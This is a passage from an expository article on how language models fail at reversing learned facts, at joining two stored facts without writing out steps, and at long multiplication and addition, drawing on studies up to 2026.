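The training data fix three of the cells, which link Alice to Bob (her husband) and each person to their own name. No sentence fixes x, the link from Bob to Alice. If x is 0, the nuclear norm is √5 (about 2.24). If x is 1, the two rows are identical and the norm falls to its minimum of 2, so training fills in the missing link. Without the identity sentences, only the link from Alice to Bob is fixed. The norm is then 1 + x (for x of zero or more), which is smallest when x is 0, so the link from Bob to Alice stays empty.

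The method is fragile in a real language model. When Ma and colleagues replaced the sentence about the wife of Alice's husband with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse any facts. It often repeated the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Longer names also lowered the score, from close to 100 percent when each "name" was a one-token number to 10 percent for three-token names. Halving weight decay, a routine training setting, from its best value reduced it to 12 percent.

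The sentence "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is arguably a reversed fact in disguise, since Alice's husband is Bob, but it doesn't mention Bob, and a model can complete it by copying "Alice" from earlier in the sentence. To answer the test question, the model has to treat "Bob" and "Alice's husband" as the same person because both have the name Bob, and then infer that Bob's wife is Alice. This takes modest abstraction, which the models learned through ordinary next-word training. The limit therefore isn't absolute even for these models, though getting around it required artificial sentences about every couple.

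### Two entries for one fact

A model can score well on reversed questions by storing a fact once and retrieving it in either direction, or by storing it separately for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models trained to fill in blanks to distinguish between these two possibilities.

The researchers first tested which blanks matter for reversing a fact. They compared BERT, an older model that sees the text on both sides of a blank, with a version of Google's Gemma that reads a sentence with blanks and then has to write it out in full. Both models saw the test facts only in the forward order. The table shows the percentage of these facts that each model could reverse. In the last column, the researchers never blanked out A, the item that the reversed question asks for.

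| Facts | BERT | Gemma | A never blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Small models they trained from scratch on artificial facts scored 99.5 percent or more, but also fell to zero when A was never blank. Most of the other facts, or at least a large share, appeared in both orders throughout. As with GPT-3, seeing other facts in both orders wasn't enough, because the model had to be trained to predict the very item that would later be the answer.

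Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the network's internal activity for a fact with its activity for the same fact in reverse. The two were far apart, whereas they should be close together if the model had one record for both. In the blank-filling version of the next-word design, the reversed fact was about as far from the original as other facts were, and somewhat farther than facts about the same subject.

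A model could store a fact and its reverse separately and still link them by a fixed rule, such as a single step that leads from any fact to its reverse. To test for this, the researchers took the difference between the model's activity for each fact and for its reverse, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between unrelated facts. For models that rewrite a blanked sentence, the classifier did no better than chance. For BERT-style models, it could recognize an unrelated fact but couldn't tell a reversal from another fact about the same subject.

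This is decent evidence for separate records but not proof, because the distances are averages over 20 facts and a linear classifier can't detect a more complicated rule. The result fits the theory from Jeon and colleagues, although their talk of "shared storage" may suggest otherwise. In their model, A leads to B through Y(B, A), and B leads to A through a different number, Y(A, B). Blank-filling raises both numbers because sometimes B is blank and sometimes A is. The model shares the link from B to A, which it can use wherever the blank is.

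If the finding holds up, blank-filling fixes the score on reversed questions by making the model learn each fact twice. That is enough to answer who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it is much weaker evidence that the model has formed a single, general idea of the fact. A question asked in a new way may need a third record. The identity bridge might be an exception, but nobody in this work compared the internal records it produces in the same way.

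### How recent frontier models do

On real facts, the gap in the best models is now small. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and reverse questions asked for the one that comes first. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to continue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed this check for 95 to 98 percent of the facts.

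When it had to answer immediately, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 percent of direct questions about facts it had stored and 74.0 percent of reverse questions about them. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions, as GPT-3 had, but rewording a question made no significant difference for any of the 13.

Comparing the nine-point gap with the zero of 2023 is a misleading way to measure improvement, because nobody controlled the order in which these facts appeared in GPT-5's training text, and Wikipedia text about a subject often states the same fact both ways. In Jeon and colleagues' controlled experiment, Qwen3.5, a recent model designed for reasoning, learned facts in one order almost perfectly but reversed at most 3 percent of them. Wide coverage in the training text can hide the reversal curse without removing it. Rare facts are the most likely to be affected, because they may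 appear only once and so in only one order.

The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models do store the two-way association but have trouble recalling it, much as people can recognize a name that they can't bring to mind. Results from Lin and colleagues suggest caution, because when the options contain the right name, a model can start from each option and recall forward, so it may not need a backward link.

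Letting GPT-5 reason before answering nearly closed the gap between direct and reverse questions, from 9 points to 2. Its score rose by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones. The questions need no deduction, so the reasoning must help in some other way. Calderon and colleagues compare this to recalling a word on the tip of the tongue, which people often do by thinking of related things. A reasoning model may also be creating its own multiple-choice options by writing down candidate answers and checking each in the direction it learned the fact.

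If so, a chain of thought works around the one-way link without fixing it, and it should fail when the model doesn't generate the right candidate. Jeon and colleagues' test of Qwen3.5 can't settle this because they limited answers to 32 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.

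## Questions that require joining two facts

A model that has learned two facts may still be unable to use them together. Answering a two-hop question requires joining two facts through an item the question doesn't name, called the bridge entity. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" One fact links the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the other links Lennon to Yoko Ono.

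A model that may write out its steps can split this into two easy questions. It writes "John Lennon" and then only has to name Lennon's spouse. A model that has to answer at once must find Lennon in its weights and use him as the starting point for a second search, all before the first word of the answer. This makes the question a strict test of stored knowledge. If a model's facts are only pieces of text that it can continue from the right opening words, it will fail, because the opening words of the second fact appear nowhere.

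### Right answers without a join

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model joined two facts. Many web pages about "Imagine" also mention Yoko Ono, so a model could link the song to her directly. It could also score well by guessing if most of the test's questions have one of a few common answers.

Researchers can try to drop every question whose starting subject and final answer appear together in training text. But developers of commercial models rarely publish that text, and Balesni and colleagues note that filtering such a large amount is notoriously difficult. They cite work by Yang and colleagues (2025) suggesting that memorization explains most, but not all, of the correct answers models give to two-fact questions without writing out the steps.

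Results from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, suggest how much these shortcuts can matter. They gave Llama 3 8B questions that required two, three or four real facts. Among questions for which the model could recall every fact separately, it answered 59 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, 41 percent of the three-hop questions and 41 percent of the four-hop questions. If the model had joined the facts one by one, accuracy should have dropped again when a fourth was added. The four-hop questions that passed this filter may have been about more famous things, but a direct association between the starting point of the question and its answer is at least as likely an explanation.

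A single model can both join two facts and use shortcuts. According to Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both real two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits.

### Two invented facts, or one

Balesni and colleagues ruled out both shortcuts by making up the facts. They generated 693 trios of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts never appeared in the same training document. For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without intermediate steps, to teach the models to join facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

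The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but they scored at chance when they had to answer at once. The researchers found no sign of partial learning in the two open models, which gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question. Training on 450 examples of joined facts had not helped the models join the other 243 without writing out the steps.

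The models did better on easier versions of the task. Llama 3 8B scored above chance when both facts were in the same training document, but this is weak evidence of joining because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, such a document trains the model to predict the city from Russ directly. It also scored above chance when both facts were in the prompt, mixed in with ten other trios, which does show that it joined facts, but only ones given in context.

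The most informative variant combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked for that language's release year. Across 17 sets of facts, the model correctly recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. Without writing any steps, it answered about 20 percent of the joined questions correctly, or roughly a third of those for which it could recall both facts. No text connects Nadia with the year of Scala's release, so the model must have joined the two facts inside the network.

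This result rules out the claim that language models can't join stored facts at all. Balesni and colleagues found it surprising and didn't explain why using one invented fact gave a different result from using two. They summarize it by saying that one of the facts has to come from pre-training. But the order of the facts also matters, and in all 17 sets the invented fact came first and the real one second.

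### Real facts in unlikely combinations

In a test published in January 2026, a researcher combined real facts in ways that nobody is likely to have written down. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question starts with a writer's age at death, uses that number to find a US state by the order in which states joined the union, and has that state's flower as its answer. The researcher chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8 percent of the questions right when it could reason first, so missing knowledge explains very little of the results that follow.

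When answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop questions right. Two newer models did much better, especially when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
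| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

The filler gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers, but it contains no information about the question and records no intermediate result. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. The researcher got around this by writing the start of the model's answer and counting any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. The service that relayed the replies might still have hidden some reasoning, and the researcher put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a bit under 10 percent. The model's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against such inflation, since hidden reasoning would have helped there too.

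Progress has also been uneven. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. When the researcher kept only better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini's fell from 60 to 53. But the improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be consistent with a fixed limit of one hop.

A further experiment shows that the difficulty comes more from having to do the steps in order than from the number of steps. When the models had to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 percent. The network can look up both numbers at the same time. The scores fell to 7.3 and 36.0 percent when the researcher asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. This last lookup can't begin until the sum is known.

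The newest results come from Rohan Subramani, who in September 2026 compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each prompt at least 20 times on each model. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning in any of the replies. Several prompts were versions of one question. A city's airport is named after an inventor, and the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions differ in how they identify the city.

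| How the question identifies the city | Astra, % correct | Sol, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. These are rough figures from a small, informal set of questions, and the rows above are among those he found most instructive. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so only a handful of elements are likely answers, and the 20 percent in the last row could be luck. But the gap between the models is too consistent to dismiss, since Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

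Astra may also differ from earlier models in its design. Fortune (2026) reported that it is a looped transformer, which sends its internal activity through the same block of layers several times before producing a word. Subramani suspects that looping helps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in the early layers, rather than by making the network deeper. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, says that Astra's hidden depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's.

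### Whether the second fact comes too late

That idea rests on an older explanation of why two-hop questions are hard. In an ordinary transformer, information passes through the layers once, in order, and earlier studies suggest that each fact is stored mostly in a few neighboring layers. Suppose layer 20 holds the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine" and layer 10 holds the fact that he married Yoko Ono. By the time the network has identified Lennon, it has already passed layer 10. The model can combine the two facts only if the second is stored in a later layer than the first.

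Biran and colleagues (2024) found some direct evidence for this. In many of the failures they studied, the network had identified the bridge entity, but its later layers did not use it. Answers improved when the researchers copied the network's activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between could process it again.

But Balesni and colleagues showed that layer order can't be the whole explanation. If facts were scattered evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, and models should score about 50 percent instead of zero. The researchers also forced the right order on Llama 3 8B by training only its lower layers on the first fact of each pair and only its higher layers on the second, and the model still couldn't join them. They then trained the network to represent the bridge entity in layer 10, which worked for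 the training questions but not for new ones.

They suspect that the network represents a name it is about to write differently from a name it has read. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce Hay, whereas training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from Hay as a name it has read. A network that has found Hay in the first form may be unable to use it in the second. Writing the name down converts it to the second form, because the network can then read it.

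The multi-hop experiments by Liu and colleagues give another reason to doubt the layer order. They read out which names the network was representing at each layer when it answered correctly. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question. The first bridge entity became readable only at layer 5.6, at the word the question starts from. They conclude that the network recalls many related facts early and later selects among them, rather than working through the hops in order.

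This finding concerns correct answers to ordinary questions about real facts, where the starting entity and the answer may be associated in training text. An answer that is readable before the bridge entity looks more like the result of such an association than of a join, and Liu and colleagues compare it to intuition. They found no reversal of the order in two-hop questions, and tested only Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J-6B. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using four-hop scores to measure joining than against the claim that a true join needs its steps in order.

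### What very long training produces

Small transformers can learn to join facts if training continues long after they have memorized their training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on many single artificial facts and on two-hop combinations of some of them. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions, but only if the bridge entity had also linked two facts in the training data.

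Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, worked out which of the two facts matters. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact individually, but included only some of the facts in combinations. They then tested it on new combinations, grouped by whether each fact had appeared in a combination during training.

| First fact used in combinations | Second fact used in combinations | Result after long training |
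|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy |
| No | Yes | Clear but later improvement |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The pattern depends entirely on the second fact, which Zhang and colleagues explain by the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They learn to do that only for facts that appear as the second half of a combination in training.

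Two experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this diagnosis. In the first, they gave the upper layers extra training on the neglected facts, presented as internal activity instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions. In the second, they built a looped version in which the upper four layers used the same weights as the lower four, and it succeeded in all four cases. When the same layers do both lookups, a fact learned once can be used in either lookup.

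An ordinary transformer, by contrast, needs a separate copy of each fact for the second lookup, much as models seem to keep separate records for a fact and its reverse. This limit meets the earlier test for a principled one, because more training and more combinations help only with facts that already appear in combinations. However, it applies to latent reasoning in a network with distinct layers, not to language models in general. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could join two invented facts when allowed to write out their reasoning.

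Looping alone may not be enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a plain looped transformer on a similar task, and it correctly answered at most 1.2 percent of the questions whose bridge entity had never served as a bridge. They think it needed many more combinations per fact than they supplied. They then designed a looped model that passes the bridge entity from the first loop to the second in the same form as an input word. Two of its three variants answered these questions almost perfectly.

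That success came from scoring the model only on its answers. When Zhang and Chen switched to next-word training, one of the two successful variants failed completely. The other peaked at an average of 78 percent and then declined, ending between 14 and 86 percent depending on the run. It could still recall both single facts throughout the decline. In this small artificial world, ordinary next-word training could teach the general method and later weaken it. If that also happens in large models, a model could lose the ability as training continues, even if its developer supplied the right examples and a suitable design.

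### Exposure in pre-training

These artificial tasks use symbols, but Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in English in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text also included statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For the other group, it included only single facts, and everyone's friend and enemy belonged to the same group as they did.

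Given only single facts, the models recalled up to 97 percent of the facts but answered almost no two-hop questions. Adding combined statements and then fine-tuning on two-hop questions about some of the first group raised the score on the rest of that group to as much as 76 percent. The score on the second group stayed at 1 or 2 percent in all nine formats the researchers used for the added text. Scores on three-hop questions also stayed at 1 or 2 percent for both groups.

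The wording of the combined statements also mattered. When they always named the friend, the two-hop score was 2 percent even for the first group, so training on text that spelled out the middle step did not teach these models to do that step without writing it out. When the statements left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did, the score was 54 percent with plain sentences and 71 percent with a structured format.

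Even the 76 percent may overstate the models' ability to join facts. The combined statements were about the same people as the test questions, so the models may have recalled some of the right answers. Karmim and colleagues interpret their result similarly, as evidence of associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable method.

They conclude that exposure to combinations during pre-training is necessary for latent joining. Llama 3 8B's success with Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is consistent with this. She had never appeared in any combination, but Scala had, because pre-training text is full of sentences that refer to a programming language indirectly and go on to say something about it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, joining works when a new first fact is followed by a familiar second one, as with Nadia. It fails when both facts are invented, and the facts about Karmim and colleagues'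 second group fall into this case.

On this account, the relevant exposure is to the bridge entity and the fact that follows it. This would explain why one real fact was enough in Balesni and colleagues' experiments. It also predicts that models should fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one, which those experiments could have tested.

It also suggests why large models have improved without a general method for joining facts. The more text a model is trained on, the more facts appear in that text as the second half of some combination, and each of those facts becomes available for joining. For such facts, the failure behaves like a distribution gap that closes one fact at a time. Rare or newly learned facts should remain harder to join. Progress on longer chains may also be slow, because Yao and colleagues (2025), cited by Karmim and colleagues, found that the training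 data needed for latent reasoning grows exponentially with the number of hops.

These results don't show that Gemini 3 Pro or Astra works this way. Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model can't make up for a missing training signal, and the three sizes they tested did fail equally, but even the largest had only 774 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Nobody outside Google and OpenAI knows which combinations of facts those companies' models were trained on.

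### Two hops within the prompt

Joining facts is hard to learn even when the model doesn't have to recall them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers and several other designs, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on a trillion tokens or more of filtered web text. He then gave them seven short sentences. Three stated people's birth years, three said that another person was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

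Almost every model scored within five points of chance. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50 percent, the score expected from following the link a quarter of the time and guessing otherwise. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences. The same models were nearly perfect when a sentence directly stated the year asked for.

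These models had received no fine-tuning, so the result shows that models learn two-hop reasoning very slowly from ordinary web text. It is not evidence about where facts are stored in the weights, because all the facts were in the prompt. The transformer design is probably not the cause, since more heavily trained transformers can do such tasks. In the January 2026 test, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly without writing out steps when the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the problem.

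Small models can also learn to join facts if their training includes examples. In earlier experiments that Allen-Zhu describes, a transformer with fewer than 100 million weights and some added links between neighboring tokens saw chains of facts throughout its training, and it quickly became almost perfect at following such chains in the prompt. It learned what models about a hundred times its size had not, as we would expect if a distribution gap caused their failure.

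Allen-Zhu therefore advises developers to include simple two-hop examples well before pre-training reaches its first trillion tokens. He expects the skill to be hard to add later, because in his earlier work on error correction, fine-tuning failed unless it lasted about as long as pre-training.

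## Accuracy that falls as a calculation gets deeper

A two-hop question has two dependent steps. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes dozens, but requires knowing only the times table. Multiplication is therefore a good test of whether a model can chain steps when it already has the knowledge it needs. The best-known evidence comes from Dziri and colleagues, who in early 2023 measured how quickly the accuracy of GPT-4 and its predecessors fell as calculations grew.

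### A calculation drawn as a graph

To put different tasks on one scale, Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a computation graph. Every value in the calculation is a node, and arrows lead from it to the values computed from it. For 7 × 49, the nodes form five layers:

- Layer 0 holds the digits 7, 4 and 9.
- Layer 1 holds 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28.
- Layer 2 holds the two parts of 63, the 3 to write down and the 6 to carry.
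- Layer 3 holds 28 + 6 = 34.
- Layer 4 joins 34 and 3 into 343.

The reasoning depth is the number of the last layer, here 4. Doing steps in parallel can't shorten this chain, because the solver needs the carry before it can compute 34. Reasoning width is meant to capture how many values the solver must track at once. Its formal definition is the most common distance between a node and its nearest input, which is a strange way to measure that. A simpler measure is average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth. For 7 × 49 it is 9/4, or 2.25.

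They used three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was the logic grid puzzle, often called Einstein's puzzle, in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where and owns what. In the third, the solver picks numbers from a list to get the highest total, but may not pick two numbers next to each other. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5, which total 8.

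The efficient way to solve the list problem is dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let a(i) be the number at position i, and best(i) the highest total available from that position to the end:

best(i) = max(best(i+1), a(i) + best(i+2), 0)

The first option skips a(i), and the second includes a(i) and skips its neighbor. The best totals in the example, calculated from right to left, are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. Each total after the first depends on totals already calculated, so a longer list makes a deeper graph.

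### Near perfect inside the training sizes, lost outside them

GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit products right, and ChatGPT got 55 percent. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 fell to 4 percent, a figure that *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) quotes from the same work. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Solved examples in the prompt helped little. GPT-4 did better when the examples included written steps, but its accuracy still dropped to zero as the problems grew.

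To test whether the models had seen too few such problems, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers, with numbers of up to three digits by three or four digits by two. They did the same with about 142,000 list problems of up to five numbers, and 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on problems of these sizes, including held-out problems, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But its accuracy collapsed on larger problems.

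Next they trained it on complete worked solutions, which for multiplication went up to three-digit by two-digit problems. The outcome was the same. This result is stronger evidence that the model hadn't learned the method, because the worked solutions spell out each step: multiply, write down a digit, carry, move left. A model that had learned the method should be able to repeat those steps for a number with one more digit.

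Longer training didn't improve accuracy on larger numbers either. Dziri and colleagues looked for grokking, the delayed improvement that small transformers can show when they learn to join facts. They ran 60 passes through the questions and answers, which cost $50,000, and 40 passes through the worked solutions, which cost another $40,000. Training on every size of interest isn't realistic, because covering all products of numbers with up to five digits would take about 9.1 billion examples. They estimated that this would cost $12 million with answers alone and $700 million with worked solutions.

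### The case for matched fragments

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models use "linearized subgraph matching", meaning that they match pieces of a problem to pieces of calculations seen in training. On this account, a model can solve a new problem if the pieces are familiar, but it fails when the problem requires longer chains of steps than its training contained.

Partly correct answers are one sign of this. The models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle wrong. To predict which digits a model could get without doing the whole calculation, the researchers used relative information gain:

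RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. The result is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y. The values below are for two numbers of three to five digits each.

| Digits known | Digit to predict | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one number | Last digit of the product | 0.22 |
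| Last digits of both | Last digit of the product | 1.00 |
| Last digits of both | Second-to-last digit | 0.10 |
| First digits of both | First digit of the product | 0.79 |
| First digits of both | Second digit | 0.09 |

The calculation 34 × 57 = 1,938 shows why. The last digit follows from 4 × 7 = 28. The product of two-digit numbers that begin with 3 and 5 is between 1,500 and 2,301, so the first digit must be 1 or 2. But the 9 and the 3 in the middle depend on all four input digits.

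GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 mostly followed these predictions, as did GPT-3 after fine-tuning on worked solutions. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes exceptions, in which models get the first digit of a product right but the last one wrong, although finding the last digit requires only one entry from the times table. Relative information gain measures whether a shortcut exists, but a model may not learn it during training.

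Models can also learn to get a digit partly right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models without chat training on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models wrote a wrong digit in the low columns, it was usually odd if the correct digit was odd and even if it was even. In the high columns, their wrong digits tended to be off by one, as they would be after a missed carry. These models seem to combine partial clues about each digit, much like the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found for addition.

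The most direct evidence for matched fragments comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones. For each value in the model's solutions, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the whole chain of computation leading to it occurred in the training data. Chains from correct solutions occurred significantly more often than chains from incorrect ones, both in multiplication and in the list problem.

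This comparison is weakened because the chains came from the model's own solutions, including their mistakes. The training solutions are all correct, so a chain that contains 7 × 8 = 54 can't match anything in them. A model that followed the general method but made occasional random slips would therefore also show more matches in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A fairer test would count the chains that the correct solution requires, and compare problems the model solved with problems it missed.

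Dziri and colleagues also sorted the mistakes within each solution. Values near the inputs were almost all correct, but the share of correct values fell toward zero in deeper layers of the calculation. Most of the wrong values there came from applying a correct step to wrong earlier values. The researchers conclude that the models had memorized single steps but couldn't combine them, though a model that had learned the method and made one mistake would produce the same pattern.

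When fine-tuned GPT-3 multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from the worked solutions, 82.3 percent of its correct final answers followed written steps with at least one error. Those answers can't all have come from the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model memorized the products during pre-training, but it may also have computed some of them internally. The model got most problems of this size wrong, so the percentage probably describes few answers.

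### What would count against this reading

If a model reliably solved problems far larger than those it was trained on, it would be hard to explain this as matching fragments of its training data, because the longest chains of steps in such problems can't have occurred in training. New problems of a familiar size are a much weaker test.

The account also needs a minimum size for a fragment. If a single-digit product with its carry counts, then a person doing long multiplication is also combining familiar fragments. The description is a criticism only if the model depends on longer chains of steps that appeared in its training data.

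Another problem is that the graphs assume the schoolbook method of multiplication, which is reasonable for a model trained on schoolbook solutions but may not be for the released version of GPT-4. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to different openings of a worked solution. The most probable opening split one number into parts, as in 34 × 57 = 34 × 50 + 34 × 7. The depth of the schoolbook graph may therefore be a poor measure of what the model has to do.

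### From one fine-tuned model to all transformers

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples missing from its training, but the improvement didn't extend to numbers longer than those in the examples. This failure would be expected if transformers had a fundamental limit. However, the researchers fine-tuned only this one commercial model, whose weights they couldn't inspect, and they acknowledge that they couldn't afford to try more data or larger models. Their result is therefore weak evidence for a claim about transformers in general.

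Later work points to the training method. After standard training, transformers with 2 to 12 layers all got less than 1 percent of four-digit by four-digit products right, according to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*. The study behind that report, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), analyzed the inner workings of a transformer that had learned the task through implicit chain of thought, in which a model is first trained with written steps that are gradually removed until it answers directly. This model had learned which distant digits each digit of the answer depends on. The researchers blame ordinary next-word training for not encouraging this.

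The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* reports that a two-layer model that had failed completely reached 99 percent accuracy after researchers added one extra training signal. The model had learned to store partial products and retrieve them later. So even a tiny transformer can hold a working method for multiplying numbers of the size tested, though the result doesn't show that it could extend the method to longer ones.

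One of Dziri and colleagues' controls fits this explanation. They suspected that the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens caused its errors, so they trained GPT-2 XL from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million multiplication problems with factors of up to four digits. It still failed on three-digit numbers, which were well within the range of its training data, so it had failed to learn the task at all, which is a different problem from failing to extend it to larger numbers.

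The way a problem is written also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks hard because language models read numbers as a single line of symbols. When the products of individual digits are laid out in a grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, finds that changes that greatly help transformers trained from scratch, such as writing numbers with the last digit first, often can't be applied to a model that is already trained. GPT-3 was such a model, so its failure may partly reflect what pre-training had already fixed.

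Keeping track of a long calculation may be harder for a model than carrying out each step. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, on 2,446 single steps of written arithmetic. An ordinary program then showed the model three cells of a worksheet at a time and wrote down the digits it returned. With the training and the worksheet, the model solved all 220 long sums and products, while the original model working alone solved at most 23. The program controls which cells the model sees and where its digits go, so the transformer is not combining the steps unaided. In multiplication, however, the model chooses the next operation, even though its training contained only single steps.

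### Long addition in early 2026

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of the 2023 conclusions on newer models and much longer numbers. It gave seven models 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with the instruction "Write just the answer." Every model's accuracy fell as the numbers grew, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

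Misalignment is one of two kinds of mistake that account for most of the wrong answers. The model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the second number one place to the right gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, a match that would almost never happen by chance.

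The other is a close carry error, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In 152 + 243, the tens column adds up to 9 and the answer is 395, but a model that carries writes 4 as the first digit. A model that looks ahead only one digit, as small models seem to, would make mistakes in much the same places.

Together these mistakes account for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It processes digits in groups of three, and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. So a slightly longer sum could be easier for it than a shorter one, which depth alone doesn't explain.

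Recitation is a poor explanation for these errors, because misplaced columns and wrong carries are mistakes in doing column addition. The carry errors also looked largely independent of one another, as random slips would.

Bie and colleagues take the results as a sign that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But they asked for just the answer, which may have discouraged the models from writing out the columns. They tried other prompts and none worked significantly better, so the wording probably doesn't fully explain the results.

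### Multiplication from four digits to twenty

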